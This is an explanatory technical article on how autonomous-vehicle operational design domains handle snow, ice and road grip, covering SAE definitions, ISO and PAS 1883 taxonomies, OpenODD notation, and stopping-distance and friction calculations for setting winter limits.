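# Operational design domains for autonomous vehicles: setting limits for snow, ice and road grip

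## What an operational design domain is and what it is for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers design a self-driving system to handle, including kinds of road, speeds, weather, light and traffic. The system should not drive outside those conditions. Manufacturers write the ODD, and regulators ask to see it. When nobody is at the wheel, the software has to keep the car within the ODD throughout the trip.

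Winter makes it difficult to set the limits of an operational design domain (ODD), because air temperature alone is not a reliable guide to grip. A dry road at −10 °C has no water on it to freeze, so tyres may hold there nearly as well as they did in autumn. On a wet bridge at +2 °C, the water may already have turned to ice, even though the air is above freezing. The ODD needs a rule that handles both cases correctly and that the car can apply with the information it has while driving.

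### The definition

Most work on operational design domains (ODDs) starts from the definition in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, also known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature ...". A feature is a single function, such as motorway driving. The conditions include, but are not limited to, "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

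"Operating conditions" is the least precise phrase in SAE's definition of an ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE defines neither "operating condition" nor "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. "No snow", for example, could mean that no snow is falling, that none is lying on the ground, or both.

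The definition refers to a given system or feature, so each ODD applies to one function of one vehicle. A car may have a motorway function and a parking function, each with its own ODD. Shakeri adds that the ODD changes whenever the sensors or design change; for limits on ice, the same surely applies to the tyres. A feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and SAE International specifies that the feature works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at the same time. If an ODD excludes ice, a car on ice is outside it even on the right kind of motorway, in daylight and inside its mapped area.

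The words "specifically designed" make the ODD a statement of the manufacturer's intent. A system may cross a snowy car park without trouble, but snow is outside its ODD if its engineers did not design it for snow. A published limit also need not mark the point at which the technology stops working. SAE notes that manufacturers may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue potential and risk management. Judging a limit such as −5 °C therefore requires knowing why the manufacturer chose it.

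SAE's definition ends with an open list, introduced by "including, but not limited to". Heyn and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, point out that this leaves much room for interpretation and gives a manufacturer no way to argue that its list is complete. The definition includes neither temperature nor grip, so an ODD can omit both and still satisfy it.

### Who has to act when the weather turns

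SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (no limits on where or when the system can drive). The levels matter for weather limits because they determine who has to notice that conditions have got worse and who then has to act. Suppose sleet starts to fall shortly before the bridge.

With driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2), the driver supervises the whole time and decides whether it is appropriate to use the feature. The feature has an operational design domain, but SAE does not presume that the feature will enforce it.

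From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS has to detect that it is about to leave its ODD and issue a request for a human, usually the person in the driver's seat, to take over. That person has to be ready to respond but does not have to watch the road beforehand. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the human then either continues the journey or stops the car. In sleet, the human may well have to take over at about the time the road becomes hard to drive on.

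A Level 4 ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without anyone taking over. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to the depot, depending on what has gone wrong and where. SAE allows the system to operate outside its ODD for a short time while it does this. This allowance is important on a frozen bridge, where the vehicle needs grip even to stop.

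Level 5 has no ODD limits, but its standard is what a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE's examples of conditions that could stop even a Level 5 vehicle include a white-out snowstorm and glare ice, in which the vehicle would pull over and wait. Designed winter limits that the system itself has to stay within therefore apply to Levels 3 and 4.

### The network, the design and the present moment

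ISO, the international standards organisation, has separate terms for the weather a city actually gets and the state of the road at this minute, though people often call either one the "ODD". The CCAM taxonomy, a glossary funded by the European Union, reproduces both terms. Its *Target operational domain* (2024) covers the conditions in which an operator expects to deploy a system, which may include conditions outside the system's ODD. Its *Current operational domain* (2024) covers the conditions immediately around the vehicle now.

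A robotaxi company in a Nordic city has ice in its target operational domain. If its ODD excludes ice, its cars must stay parked during the hours when the roads are icy. A company that confuses the two domains will either promise a service it cannot run or include local conditions in the ODD without having built a car that can handle them.

Shakeri puts the relation into set notation. Each condition is an attribute with a list or range of possible values, and the operational domain is the set of all their combinations:

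OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

where D₁ is the set of values that the first attribute can take, and so on. The example given by Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, has three types of road (motorway, regional, rural) and two times of day, which makes six combinations. Add the surface state, meaning what lies on the road, with the values dry, wet and icy, and there are eighteen. A system built for ice-free motorways by day and night has an ODD of 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of those eighteen. The current operational domain is a single combination, for instance (motorway, night, icy), and the car may drive if that combination is one of the four.

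The test is trivial once the car has identified which combination of conditions it is in. At the bridge, it can tell that it is on a motorway at night, but it may not be able to tell whether the road is wet or icy.

### Requirement, scope of proof, rule

An ODD serves first as a design requirement. ASAM, an industry body developing a common language for writing ODDs, gives the example in its *OpenODD Concept Paper* of a motorway chauffeur whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. Engineers who build to that ODD need not design for driving through snow. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins attributes such limits to what the vehicle can perceive (cameras may work poorly in low sun) and what it can physically do (water or ice may lengthen its stopping distance). Winter can cause both problems, though not always together.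 Heavy snowfall mainly impairs perception if the road has been salted and is only wet, while clear ice under a blue sky affects almost only stopping and steering.

The same ODD then sets the scope of the safety case, the structured argument by which a manufacturer shows that its system is safe enough. According to Hawkins, the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human. The ODD also sets the scope of test sites, simulations and the data for training and validation. If the description omits surface state, nobody may have tested for it, and the manufacturer may first discover the hazard on the road. A description with every imaginable detail, however, would be too large to handle. Hawkins suggests starting coarse and adding detail where it turns out to affect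 the vehicle.

Regulators have taken up this use. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of this kind. The draft required manufacturers to provide, among other things, a safety case and a description of the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

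Finally, the vehicle enforces the ODD while it drives. Level 3 and Level 4 systems monitor their limits and do not start or continue outside them. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), recent research has moved from treating the ODD as a static description of a deployment towards using it as an input for monitoring and for deciding what to do when its conditions are no longer met.

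This last use is more demanding than the others because the car itself must detect the limit. "No driving on ice" is a clear instruction to a designer, and a test team can check the car's behaviour on a frozen track, but the car cannot follow the rule unless it can tell ice from water. The 2022 draft of the ISO standard for describing ODDs, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), excludes from its scope the monitoring requirements for the conditions it lists, so practice varies. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) finds methods ranging from checks on plain quantities, such as speed and weather, to checks that incoming data fall within the ranges defined for a machine-learning model. A check on camera data alone would be a weak defence against clear ice, which can look much like a wet road.

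### Fixed limits and changing ones

In Shakeri's notation, every attribute has a value at a time *t* and a place (*x*, *y*). The type of road and the edge of the mapped area hardly change over time, so the car can look them up from its position and locate the boundary before it sets off. If the ODD ends at a motorway exit, the system can plan the handover or the stop kilometres ahead.

Weather and surface state depend on the time as much as on the place, so a map made last summer can't show them. A car that is driving normally can end up outside its operational design domain because conditions change around it. Some of the oldest Level 4 systems avoid this problem. SAE gives the example of people movers and airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed, enclosed courses protected from the weather. Builders can't shelter cars on an open road in this way.

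Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* works through what a change of this kind does to a car following another on a motorway. German learner drivers are taught a rule of thumb: keep a gap in metres of half the speed in kilometres per hour, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. An automated car computes its gap from a physical model, in which one of the inputs is the greatest braking force available. When the road turns snowy that input falls sharply, and a gap that was safe a moment ago no longer is, though neither car has done anything. Opening the gap takes time. The Fraunhofer researchers therefore set two thresholds, one for the braking capacity the car must still have in case the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and one for the time it may take to become safe again. These decide whether the car may drive on or has to stop. (They speak of a "Snow ODD" and a "ClearWeather ODD".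 In SAE's usage these would be two regions of one ODD.)

A car can stay within its ODD through some brief changes in conditions. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. On a short stretch without them, the feature uses its digital map or follows the vehicle ahead, and it asks the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. The example does not apply well to ice, because the car has no substitute for grip if it has to brake on an icy stretch.

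### Grip and the two temperatures

Grip is the largest horizontal force that the tyres can pass to the road. Engineers express it relative to the load on the tyres, as the friction coefficient:

μ = F_max / N

Here F_max is that largest horizontal force and N is the load pressing the tyres onto the road. A 1,500 kg car presses down with a force of about 14,700 newtons. Its tyres can transmit nearly 11,800 newtons on dry asphalt, where μ is around 0.8, but less than 1,500 on smooth ice, where μ is around 0.1. On a level road, ignoring air resistance, the mass cancels out, so the maximum deceleration is μ times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.8 metres per second squared on the asphalt and 1 on the ice. This limits how quickly the car can stop from a given speed. Braking and steering share the available grip, so a tyre using all of it to slow the car has none left to turn the car.

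The friction coefficient, μ, depends on the tyre, the road surface and whatever lies between them. The same road has a different μ for a worn summer tyre than for a new winter tyre, and μ changes again when a film of water freezes on the road. Cold alone has much less effect if the road stays dry, even at −10 °C, although it stiffens the rubber and so reduces the grip of summer tyres somewhat.

Whether water on the road freezes depends on the road surface temperature, but a car's outside thermometer measures the air temperature near the bumper or door mirror. The road surface takes in heat from the sun and the ground beneath it. On a clear night it radiates heat to the sky and can end up several degrees colder than the air. After a long frost it can stay below zero for hours while mild air passes over it. On a sunny winter afternoon the surface is often warmer than the air, so the asphalt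 can be wet while the thermometer reads −3 °C. A bridge has air underneath instead of warm ground, so it tends to cool faster than the road on either side.

So a rule that forbids driving when the air temperature is below 0 °C would stop the car on the dry road but allow it onto the bridge. A rule based on surface temperature would handle the bridge correctly, at least where no salt has lowered the freezing point, but it would still stop the car on the dry road. To get both cases right, the rule must also depend on whether there is any water on the road to freeze.

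## How the permitted conditions are written down

A rule that permits driving on a cold, dry road but not on a frozen bridge has to specify what is on the road surface. The manufacturer therefore needs agreed terms for road conditions, and usually takes them from a taxonomy, a published, branching list of the conditions a vehicle may meet. The manufacturer picks the attributes that matter for its system and gives each one either a range (wind up to 10 metres per second) or a set of permitted categories (asphalt, but not gravel). It then states how to treat everything it has not mentioned, and records where one limit depends on another, such as a lower top speed in rain.

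### Two related taxonomies

Khastgir (2020) drew up the British list, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, generally known as PAS 1883, for the national standards body BSI. It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, published in August 2023 (ISO, *Road Vehicles*). BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the new version leaves out whatever the ISO text superseded.

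Both taxonomies have the same three main branches. Scenery covers everything that stays in one place, including roads, junctions, bridges, tunnels and street lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, fog and dust, light, and the radio and satellite connections the vehicle may rely on. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Snow appears in two of these branches. Falling snow is an environmental condition, while snow on the ground is part of scenery, as a condition of the road surface. A manufacturer who wants to rule out both therefore has to exclude two separate attributes, which settles Shakeri's question about what "no snow" means. Ice is also part of scenery, even though it can melt by mid-morning. In the 2022 ISO draft, scenery is whatever has a fixed location, even if its state changes, such as a bridge that opens to let ships through.

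The manufacturer decides how specific to be, but permitting a category of conditions also permits all its subcategories. In ISO's draft, a system that can handle only light rain needs an ODD that specifies light rain, since permitting "rainfall" would permit a cloudburst too. Similarly, a manufacturer that permits road surface conditions without specifying which ones has permitted driving on ice.

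A limit can also depend on time or on another attribute. ISO's draft allows a boundary such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall". Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A simple checklist can't express a limit like that, so Khastgir recommends written statements where attributes interact. The model checklist in PAS 1883 accepts asphalt and concrete, rejects cobblestones and gravel, and requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide, but has no row for rain, snow or ice.

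### How the taxonomies grade rain, snow and the road surface

The 2020 version of PAS 1883 grades the three conditions in quite different ways.

| Condition | Classes | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Light: under 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: over 100 | Millimetres per hour |
| Snowfall | Light: over 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: under 0.5 km | How far a person can see |
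| Road surface condition | Icy; snow on drivable area; wet road; standing water; flooded; mirage; contamination such as leaves or oil | None |

Rain is the best-defined condition. The manufacturer has to give its intensity in millimetres per hour and state the time and area over which it is averaged, for example one minute at a rain gauge or one cell of a radar image. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the shower directly above the car may be much heavier than the average. The five intensity classes are optional. Neighbouring classes share their end points, so a programmer has to decide whether rain of exactly 7.6 mm/h counts as moderate or heavy.

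ISO appears to have kept at least part of this scale. Its draft also defines light rain as less than 2.5 mm/h. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) has a diagram of part of the ISO taxonomy, which includes a class from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h.

For snowfall, Khastgir uses visibility as a person would judge it, and only where snow alone is obscuring the view. Khastgir chose this measure because snowfall rates are hard to measure and the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. But visibility doesn't measure build-up either, since six hours of light snow can leave a much deeper layer on a road than ten minutes of heavy snow. Khastgir also notes, when discussing fog and dust, that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. This excludes radar and most lidar, the laser scanners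 that many automated vehicles carry.

The road surface conditions have no severity scale. "Icy" has no specified thickness, area or friction coefficient, and "snow on drivable area" covers both a thin dusting and ten centimetres of packed snow. Frost and slush have no entries of their own.

PAS 1883 barely covers temperature. Khastgir mentions air and surface temperature only in a note on additional conditions that a manufacturer may consider, along with hail, freezing rain and solar flares. ISO's draft has a heading for outside air temperature but none for road surface temperature, which is the one that matters for ice.

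The draft requires anyone who extends or applies the taxonomy to provide an objective measurement for every attribute. In practice this leaves the definition of ice to each manufacturer, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard while meaning different things by "icy". The revised British guide may not help much. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* sets out the guide's scope, which includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time but mentions none for snow or ice.

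### What happens to a condition nobody listed

A taxonomy defines the terms, but a description must also follow a formal grammar for a computer to read it. ASAM announced the concept for such a grammar, OpenODD, in February 2022 (ASAM, 2022) and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an OpenODD description as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and convert it from one format to another.

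The ASAM concept paper requires every boundary to be binary, so that any situation is either inside the ODD or outside it. It offers two modes for handling attributes that an ODD doesn't mention. Restrictive mode treats them as outside the ODD, so a blank ODD permits nothing, while permissive mode treats them as inside, so a blank ODD permits everything. The names can mislead, because a document made up of sentences beginning "we allow" is normally restrictive, allowing only what it lists.

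Both modes give a clear answer for a condition that is in the taxonomy but left out by the author. They differ more seriously over a condition missing from the taxonomy itself, a point on which ASAM's paper quotes an earlier British project. Under a restrictive ODD, such a condition is clearly outside. This fits SAE's definition, since engineers can hardly have designed a system specifically for something they did not foresee. Under a permissive ODD, it is unclear whether the vehicle may drive. ASAM recommends restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole, but allows permissive mode for authors who want to describe a very wide domain.

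*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) points out that the author of an operational design domain can set the modes for individual attributes. A manufacturer might be permissive about street furniture, where an unlisted kind of bollard does little harm, and restrictive about the road surface.

Restrictive mode gives less protection in practice than the written rule suggests. Suppose an ODD permits only dry and wet roads, and the car reaches a bridge covered in frost, which PAS 1883 does not list. The written rule excludes the bridge. But if the car's software can only classify roads as "dry", "wet", "snow-covered" or "icy", it will give the frost one of those labels, and if it picks "dry", the rule will let the car drive on. Adding an "unknown" label, which the ODD does not permit, partly solves this, but the software must still detect when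 it cannot classify the surface.

### A winter clause for a robotaxi

Suppose a company wants its robotaxis to work in a city with cold winters. In plain English, the clause might read: "The taxi may drive on dry or wet city streets. In light snow it must not exceed 40 km/h. It may not drive on snow-covered or icy roads." In one of the two draft notations from ASAM's concept paper, that becomes roughly:

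```
type snow_type:    [none, light, moderate, heavy]
type surface_type: [dry, wet, snow_covered, icy, unknown]

winter_taxi: ODD:
    keep(road == city_road)
    keep(weather.snow in [none, light])
    keep(weather.snow == light => speed in [0..40]kph)
    keep(surface in [dry, wet])
    keep(all_default_values())
```

The first two lines list the possible values. Each "keep" line is a condition that must hold, and the arrow means "if this, then that". The last line makes the ODD restrictive by requiring the default value for every attribute the author did not mention.

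That last line has consequences that may be unintended. The clause doesn't cover rain, so if the default for rain is "none", the taxi is allowed to drive through puddles after a shower but has to stop during one. If the taxonomy includes air temperature, someone also has to choose a default range wide enough to include the dry road at −10 °C. In a permissive ODD, these omissions would go unnoticed because the taxi would keep driving.

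The speed limit and the type of road are clear enough. The winter words are another matter.

"Icy" is the least clear of these terms. The clause doesn't specify whether a frozen patch the size of a dinner plate makes the road icy, or whether the ice has to lie where the wheels will run. It also doesn't specify how thick the ice must be, whether gritted ice still counts, or which instrument decides. On the bridge at +2 °C, a camera may classify the road as wet, which the clause permits, while a test engineer inspecting the asphalt up close may judge it icy, which the clause forbids.

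The British scale defines "light snow" as snow with visibility of more than one kilometre. But a person judges the visibility, and few city streets have a clear view that long. "Wet" has no lower or upper limit, so two engineers could disagree about whether a damp street counts as dry or wet, and whether a deep puddle counts as wet or as standing water.

ASAM's second draft notation has a command for attaching measurements to words like these. The company could write:

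```
DETERMINE icy WHEN (grip < 0.3)
```

The 0.3 threshold is only an illustration. Under this definition, the smooth ice with a friction coefficient of about 0.1 is icy and the dry asphalt at 0.8 is not. Loose snow or spilt oil with the same low grip would also count as icy, which is useful if the limit is meant to ensure that the taxi can brake. The definition makes "icy" measurable, but only for a car that can measure or estimate grip before it needs to brake.

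Documents also need to define terms with the same numbers. To show how the command works, ASAM defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm/h with large drops is heavy by that definition but moderate on the British scale, so a manufacturer and a city that both write "no heavy rain" may disagree about whether the taxi can drive in it.

Software can check some of this. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE and Mälardalen University, wrote the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software. Their template sets a permitted range for each number. When they entered a speed limit of 31 in an ODD whose maximum was 30, the program rejected it and identified the line with the error. Some attributes have default values, and an author has to fill in the rest before the program will accept the ODD. Road surface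 condition would be a good attribute to leave without a default, because an author could otherwise forget to change it from "dry".

Skoglund and colleagues judged their version against eight criteria and found that it fully met five and only partly met the other three, which were readability, tracing requirements and integration with tests. One reason is that the code does not refer directly to the taxonomy, so somebody has to translate between the two without changing the meaning. The checks also apply only to the document. A program can reject "icyy" as a misspelling, but it cannot check whether the author has understood ice correctly.

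The most practical benefit of a machine-readable ODD may be that a program can compare it with a description of the place where the car is supposed to work. ASAM's paper compares an imaginary car with an imaginary city. The car can drive in sun and rain, at up to 50 km/h, in light or medium traffic without cyclists. The city has fog, snow, dense traffic and cyclists, and vehicles there travel at up to 60 km/h. The difference in speed is acceptable if the car can cope with faster vehicles around it, but the paper concludes that the car may not drive itself there because of the other differences. Such a comparison works only if the robotaxi company and the city use "icy" in the same way.

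### The published limits of Drive Pilot

Manufacturers give the public much less detail than the robotaxi clause contains. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz for motorways. The company's safety report describes the system's weather conditions as fair weather, and lists heavy rain, snowstorms, fog and icing among the limits that can change during a drive. It gives no measurements for these categories, so "heavy rain" may or may not mean more than 7.6 mm/h, and it is unclear how much ice counts as "icing".

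The permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued for Drive Pilot in 2023 allows the system to drive at up to 40 miles per hour, on certain highways, in daylight. Its weather limits are much vaguer than its limits on speed and light. It excludes heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any weather that is found to affect the system's performance. Ice is not named, so it has to come under the last item. That item works somewhat like restrictive mode, since it covers weather that nobody thought to list, but it only helps if someone, or some part of the car, detects in time that the weather is affecting performance.

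An outsider could not use either document to decide whether a particular drive on a frosty morning was within the ODD. Mercedes-Benz's software has to apply some threshold, and the company may have good reasons for not publishing it. Anyone who has to judge the winter limit would therefore need to ask what the thresholds are and which sensors they rely on.

In January 2026 the press reported that Mercedes-Benz was pausing the roll-out of Drive Pilot and leaving it out of the revised S-Class.

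### Deriving the limits from operating data

All of these descriptions start with people choosing limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* to derive the limits from records of conditions in which a system has already operated. They argue that experts can often state the range of a single attribute but struggle to describe how several interact, particularly when weather is involved.

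The method treats each recorded moment as a point, with one coordinate for each measurement, such as air temperature, humidity and speed. Around each point *xᵢ* it places a bell-shaped function, which gives any new situation *x* a score between 0 and 1 for how close it is:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ controls how far the point's influence reaches in each direction. It reaches further where recorded points lie close together, so that an isolated record does not vouch for a large area around it. The method then combines the scores from all *N* points:

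α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points give a new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others are too far away to count, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation is inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using records they had kept back, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of acceptable situations. If they also have examples of situations that must stay outside the ODD, the method shrinks the functions near those examples until it excludes every one.

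The researchers tested this method on artificial data and on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, not on cars. In the aircraft test, more than 99% of the situations the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to allow 10% wrong exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the valid situations for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover the rest. A simple outline drawn around the data wrongly accepted 55% of test points in a forbidden region. The new method accepted only 4%, and about 0.5% once the researchers had supplied examples from that region.

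For winter driving, such a boundary could follow a combination like "damp, just above freezing, before sunrise" without anyone having to write it down. But Christensen and colleagues themselves warn that the result shows where data are plentiful, which may not be where driving is safe. The ODD therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't.

Black ice fits that warning. A car that crosses a frozen bridge without needing to brake records an uneventful drive at +2 °C on a road that looked wet. If the records do not include grip, each such crossing makes the situation look more familiar and moves it further inside the boundary. The researchers present their method as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case. For ice, it would need both grip measurements and exclusions written by experts.

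### Adding probabilities

Even a well-defined boundary doesn't show how common or rare each situation inside it is. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds this information. Its example is an automatic train, but the method is more general. An engineer lists the attributes and their classes, much as in a taxonomy, and gives each class a probability, such as how often the wind is strong or the temperature is very low. The engineer then describes how the attributes depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination.

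The purpose of writing down the permitted conditions is to make test results meaningful. If a robotaxi detects 99% of obstacles in clear weather and 90% in snowfall, a test team that runs half its tests in snow will report 94.5%. In a city where it snows 5% of the time, the true figure is 98.55%, solely because the mix of weather is different.

The probabilities also help to decide how many tests are enough. Wiesbrock gives this estimate for the number *n* of randomly chosen test cases:

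n ≥ (z / d)² × p

Here *p* is the observed failure rate, *d* is the margin of error the team will accept, and *z* depends on how confident the team wants to be (1.96 for 95% confidence). If the failure rate is one in a thousand and the margin is half that, the team needs about 15,400 cases.

For ice, however, a representative sample is a poor test. If 1% of driving in the city is on ice, only about 154 of those cases will be icy. Even if the taxi failed ten times as often on ice as it does overall, the team should expect only one or two failures there. Wiesbrock describes the same weakness in a system for detecting people on railway tracks. It could meet its target on average while missing people with dark skin far more often than people with light skin. The remedy is to select cases that share the attribute in question and test them against the target separately. A winter ODD that includes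 ice would likewise need a full set of tests on ice alone.

Wiesbrock's method divides each class of conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it. If the robotaxi stops reliably on gritted ice but slides on smooth ice, the method would split "icy" into two classes, and the ODD could then permit one and exclude the other. The method needs clear classes as much as the other approaches do, and it does not determine where the ODD should end.

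## How to derive a weather limit from sight distance and grip

An automated car must be able to stop within the distance it can reliably see. Ice lengthens the stopping distance, fog shortens the sight distance, and heavy snow does both. An engineer can therefore calculate a weather limit, at least roughly, from speed, friction coefficient and detection range.

### The stopping inequality

On a flat, straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead, the requirement is:

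v·t + v² / (2μg) ≤ R

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and t is the response time in seconds, from the moment the obstacle comes into range until the brakes take hold. μ is the friction coefficient, and g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared). R is the distance in metres at which the car reliably detects anything it would have to stop for. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance at the maximum deceleration, μg.

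At 50 km/h, braking alone takes about 12 metres at μ = 0.8, 33 metres at 0.3 and 98 metres at 0.1. A response time of half a second adds 7 metres in each case. Solving the inequality for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = μg × (√(t² + 2R / (μg)) − t)

If R is 60 metres and t is 0.5 seconds, that speed is about 97 km/h at μ = 0.8, 63 km/h at 0.3 and 37 km/h at 0.1.

An automated car's response time includes the time its software takes to detect and classify an object, as *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) points out. A slower response reduces the highest speed much more on a dry road than on ice. If the system took 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, that speed would fall from 97 to 76 km/h on the dry road, but only from 37 to 34 km/h on ice. The car uses nearly all of the 60 metres on ice for braking, so faster software can't make up for lost grip.

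The table uses typical friction coefficients from *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025). The last two columns apply the inequality to these coefficients, with the same R and t.

| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed if R = 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt or concrete | 0.7 to 0.8 | 12 to 14 m | 92 to 97 km/h |
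| Wet asphalt or concrete | 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 to 25 m | 71 to 79 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 to 0.3 | 33 to 49 m | 52 to 63 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 to 0.2 | 49 to 98 m | 37 to 52 km/h |

Teconer (2022), a Finnish company, gives similar friction coefficients of 0.80 ± 0.10 on a dry road and 0.20 or less on thick, hard ice with any tyre. A safe limit has to use the low end of each range, and each surface needs its own range. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* groups "wet or icy" asphalt together at 0.1 to 0.6, which would allow a top speed anywhere from 37 to 86 km/h.

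A minimum μ is of little use unless the manufacturer also states how to measure it. Wallman and Åström's *Friction measurement methods and the correlation between road friction and traffic safety* found that every country had its own instruments and methods, and that the results were not directly comparable. The μ in the inequality has to be the grip that the car gets from its own tyres.

*Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Sadek and Qiao, 2026) applied nearly the same inequality to motorways around Buffalo, New York. It used grip and visibility readings, taken every ten minutes by a roadside weather station, to calculate the highest speed at which a driver could stop within view, with an extra time gap for safety. But a single station on a university campus supplied the readings for the whole network, so a frozen bridge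 elsewhere would not have lowered the recommended speed. The recommendations were also for human drivers. The limit for an automated car must be based on the range of its own sensors, which may differ a lot from how far a person can see.

### Slopes, curves and other vehicles

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines factors that simple braking formulas leave out, including slope. On a descent at angle θ, gravity reduces the maximum deceleration from μg to g(μ cos θ − sin θ). A 6% descent adds only about a metre to the braking distance from 50 km/h on dry asphalt. At μ = 0.1, the same descent increases that distance from 98 metres to about 246, and on a 10% descent the car can't stop. A winter limit therefore needs a maximum gradient or a list of hills to avoid.

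Curves use up grip as well. Braking and cornering together have to satisfy:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where a_x is the deceleration from braking and a_y is the sideways acceleration that keeps the car on the curve, equal to v² divided by the curve's radius. At 50 km/h on an unbanked bend with a radius of 200 metres, a_y is about 0.96 metres per second squared. Dry asphalt offers 7.8 in total, so the car can still brake almost fully. Ice at μ = 0.1 offers 0.98, which leaves about 0.18 for braking.

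*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. A car followed another that braked hard to a stop, on dry, wet and snow-covered roads with μ set to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. One controller kept within limits on following distance, braking and steering that the researchers had calculated for dry grip and good visibility. It succeeded in every dry run but failed in half of the snow runs. It usually had enough room to stop, but it braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. A second controller, whose limits changed with the road surface and visibility, completed all 54 runs. It got its μ from a camera-based model that labelled the road "dry", "wet" or "snow" and had no label for ice. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the simulated roads had only those three surfaces.

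The stopping inequality also assumes that the obstacle is standing still. If it is a moving vehicle, that vehicle needs some distance to stop too, so the car behind can normally follow more closely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Koopman and colleagues analyse, includes a formula for the gap. Leaving out its allowance for a car that is still accelerating, the formula for two vehicles at the same speed is:

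gap ≥ v·t + v² / (2μ₁g) − v² / (2μ₂g)

where μ₁ is the grip of the car behind and μ₂ that of the vehicle in front. At 50 km/h with equal grip, the two braking distances cancel and a gap of 7 metres is enough. Suppose, however, that the vehicle in front has already crossed the frozen bridge and brakes on dry asphalt, while the car behind is still on the ice. With μ₂ at 0.8 and μ₁ at 0.1, the gap has to be about 93 metres. Koopman and colleagues consider changes in conditions during hard braking an especially difficult case.

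An automated car can also be hit from behind. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists not hitting anyone from behind as the first RSS rule, which makes the following driver responsible for the gap. The rule doesn't protect an automated car from a human who follows too closely on worn tyres. If the automated car brakes from 50 km/h at μ = 0.3, it stops in 33 metres, but a following car with half the grip needs 66. Driving more slowly may even increase the risk if everyone else is doing 80 km/h. The manufacturer has to deal with this risk separately, for instance by excluding fast roads when there is ice.

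### How weather shortens the sight distance

The detection range R depends on the object as well as the sensor and the weather. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, tested a lidar in rain with a whiteboard, a dummy and a car as targets, at distances of 15, 20 and 40 metres. They calculated the detection range from measurements of how strongly each target reflected the laser. The range for the car fell from 174 metres in dry weather to 90 metres in light rain of 2.5 mm/h.

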